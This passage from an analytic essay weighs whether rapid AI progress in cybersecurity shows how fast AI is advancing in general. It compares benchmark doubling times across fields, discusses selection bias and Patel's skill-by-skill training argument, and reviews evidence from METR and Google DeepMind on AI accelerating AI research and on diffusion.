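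Wiblin retracted only part of his claim. He put the chance that people had overstated the model's hacking ability at 50%, and he still holds that AI has become "a huge deal for cybersecurity". The 80,000 Hours podcast often warns about the dangers of AI, so listeners could expect an alarming video from its host and learned little from it. They would not have expected him to withdraw its most quotable line, which makes the more modest claim he kept after checking better evidence than the one he made in April.

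## Whether cyber progress shows how fast AI in general is improving

Wiblin's remaining claim is only about cybersecurity, so treating it as a sign of how fast all AI is improving requires a further argument. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form theories about it, test them and follow a long plan. A model that gets better at these things should also get better at other intellectual work, particularly if hacking ability comes from general strength in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic says.

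Hacking could improve much faster than skills that are harder to check or that companies care less about, so progress in hacking may not show how fast AI in general is improving. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can easily tell whether an attempt succeeded. In hacking it usually can, by checking whether the model retrieved the flag or crashed the program. A staffing plan for a hospital ward has no such test. AI companies also put disproportionate effort into code, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, and most hacking is work with code.

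Epoch AI found that three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but it has the same doubt about this finding because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that setting. A computer scores WeirdML too, so automatic checking alone doesn't guarantee faster progress. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest speed-up.

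Automatic checks can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a few of the real programming tasks from its trial with experienced developers. The agent's code often passed every automatic test, but it very rarely passed a manual review.

### How fast other fields are improving

The broadest comparison using a single measure is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took nine existing benchmarks, measured or estimated how long the tasks take people, and calculated time horizons from published scores. Many developers publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to calculate both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In those cases METR used the average slope from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The estimated horizon depends on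 this slope. For example, if every task takes a person one hour and a model passes 60% of them, its 50% horizon is about 1.6 hours with METR's slope, but about 1.3 hours if each doubling of length triples the odds of failure.

Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. Those for Tesla's self-driving software were growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

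AISI's biology test is a useful contrast because its questions are open-ended. People with relevant PhDs score 38% on it, while models scored roughly 23% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. The odds of a correct answer, which unlike a percentage can keep doubling, rose about fivefold in those three years. The lower half of the table shows the same calculation for four benchmarks from the AI Digest survey, using scores from the start and end of 2025.

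| Field | What doubles | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (AISI's tasks) | 80% time horizon | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Software (METR's tasks) | 50% time horizon | since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| Contest mathematics | 50% time horizon | to mid-2025 | about 3 months |
| Visual computer use | 50% time horizon | to early 2025 | similar to the other METR benchmarks |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | performance between failures | to mid-2025 | about 20 months |
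| Capture-the-flag tasks (Cybench) | odds of success | 2025 | 3.9 months |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | odds of success | 2025 | 4.0 months |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | odds of success | 2025 | 6.7 months, or 17 counting from o3 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | odds of success | 2025 | 2.4 months, or 11 counting from o3 |
| Biology questions (AISI) | odds of a correct answer | 2022 to 2025 | about 15 months |

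The time-horizon rows can be compared with one another if they cover the same period. Software looks slower than cyber mainly because its row starts in 2019. For the period since late 2024, AISI put the doubling time for software at 4.2 months, slightly shorter than for cyber. The self-driving row measures something different. The odds rows are only roughly comparable with one another, because scores rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard. They aren't directly comparable with time horizons, because doubling the odds of success is equivalent to doubling the time horizon only if doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure.

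Even with those limits, cyber progress isn't unusually fast. Cybench, which tests hacking, and OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary office software, improved at almost the same rate in 2025. By the end of the year the best OSWorld score was 72.6%, close to the human score, which Epoch AI puts at about 73%. METR had found computer use two years behind, but it kept improving quickly, at least on short tasks like OSWorld's, which take people a median of 112 seconds.

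The biology result shows that models can be further ahead of human experts in one field than in another and still improve more slowly there. Models passed the PhD-level baseline in biology at the start of 2024, more than a year before any model completed an expert-level cyber task. By late 2025 they could write workable laboratory protocols, but still struggled to complete a longer design task from start to finish. AISI's data end in October 2025, so they don't show whether progress in biology sped up in 2026 as it did in hacking.

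The most striking result from outside cybersecurity is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A single proof can't be used to calculate a doubling time, but it does show that hacking isn't the only field with dramatic progress. However, a computer can check a formal proof, and cyber is a doubtful guide to AI in general because its results can also be checked automatically.

The table has no row for robotics, paid remote work or open-ended office projects, because METR's comparison contains no trend for them. METR also says its benchmarks barely test the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It suspects that people create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster than it is across all work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude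 across all economically valuable tasks.

### Choosing the fastest-looking field

Cybersecurity might also have become a popular example because it happened to look fast. Suppose AI improves at the same rate in 20 fields, doubling twice a year, and researchers measure each rate with a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling a year, about two-thirds of the estimates will fall between 1.5 and 2.5 doublings a year. The highest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, at about 2.9 doublings a year. An author who picks that field will report a doubling time of 4.1 months instead of the true six, while the slowest-looking field will appear to take 11 months to double.

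The size of this bias depends on how many fields the author could have chosen from. AISI has tested models in a few areas that matter for national security since November 2023, and it included hacking before the recent jump. The highest of four estimates is on average only about one standard deviation too high, which in this example would give a doubling time of 4.8 months.

A field that looked fast by luck should also fall back towards the average when researchers collect new data, but cyber didn't. After people began citing cyber progress in 2025, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the revised trend. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for cyber's fast progress. But AI could still be improving faster at hacking than at most other work, for instance because it is easy to check whether a hack worked.

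For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether cyber is typical of AI progress. A hospital deciding how quickly to patch its systems needs to know how fast AI is improving at hacking, and an average across many fields would not help.

### Skills trained one at a time

Patel gives a reason to doubt that progress in one field carries over to others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that AI companies build skills into their models one at a time. The companies buy practice environments in which a model learns, for example, to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says companies have spent billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and example answers for the exact abilities that benchmarks measure.

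Patel reasons that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the companies that keep spending must not expect that ability soon. He gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so nobody could afford to train a model for each.

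The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Companies may want revenue this year even if they expect models to learn for themselves next year. Teaching a common skill once may also be cheaper than letting every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

If Patel is right, rapid progress in hacking partly reflects how much practice companies have given their models in code and security, and AI would improve as fast in other fields only with similar practice. *The AI Progress Paradox* compares such successes to a tennis player winning one major tournament after another, which is impressive but doesn't suggest that the player could win the Tour de France. Hacking, programming and contest mathematics may likewise be so closely related that success in all three doesn't suggest similar ability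 in other fields.

WeirdML's results fit a middle position. Models improved steadily on it without special attention from companies, so some of the improvement is general. The later speed-up appeared only on measures closer to what companies train for. WeirdML is one benchmark, and it tests coding, so it can't show how much general improvement extends to very different kinds of work.

One reader of Patel's essay replied that AI could take over building skills. Thousands of AI agents at work could notice which skills they lack, create practice environments and train the next model. Each agent might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but the group could learn new jobs faster than people. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand places at once. Patel has since shortened his own forecast.

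### Is AI progress speeding up?

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

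*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, it suggests that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so 1.4 could be too low.

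The evidence depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This suggests that even well-informed observers underestimated the pace, though Mowshowitz reported their expectations only after the result was public.

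METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

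If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, does the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If compute provides between a third and a half of normal progress and doesn't speed up, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

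Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Doubling the rate then takes 4 times as much work, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold. But the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so the staff's reports are only weak support for Cotra's estimate.

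Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its main findings. The company says AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

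The two findings can both be true, because they concern different companies. If Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors, an estimate covering all developers should be lower than Anthropic's own, as METR's is. The companies also use different indexes and had to judge the causes for themselves. Automating part of a project speeds up the whole project by much less than it speeds up that part. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before.

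Five weeks after the report's first model came out, Google DeepMind had released four versions of Gemini 4. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems had helped improve their successors, and that this was a major factor in the models' quality and the faster launches. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu's account is hard to reconcile with the October report, though AI's contribution may have grown since. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Both statements come from the company, which has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview about its products.

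The evidence for acceleration is therefore fairly good for one leading developer and much weaker for the industry. It also doesn't show whether progress in cyber is a good guide to progress in other work, because AECI, like the hacking tests, consists mostly of tasks with clear answers.

### What AI can do and how widely people use it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a large acceleration in capability might change daily life slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws adapt. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. In their view, a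 forecaster can badly underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about jobs or economic growth.

Patel disagrees, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls slow diffusion an excuse for the fact that models still lack important abilities. Companies hire people all the time, and skilled immigrants start contributing almost at once. An AI that could do the same work should be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks companies would spend trillions on such an AI.

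He puts the gap between that sum and AI companies' revenue at four orders of magnitude. It was closer to three, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year by the end of 2025. The gap has been closing quickly. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's growth rate rises.

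Cybersecurity is a useful test of this disagreement because researchers measure what models can do separately from how people use them. Criminals don't need a regulator's permission to use AI, yet the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September 2026, and those attacks used familiar weaknesses. Models can therefore improve faster than people put them to use, contrary to Patel's argument, although developers' safeguards and restricted access also held attackers back. But the delay was months, far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the economy. Defenders have moved more slowly, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by early November still had no known patch.
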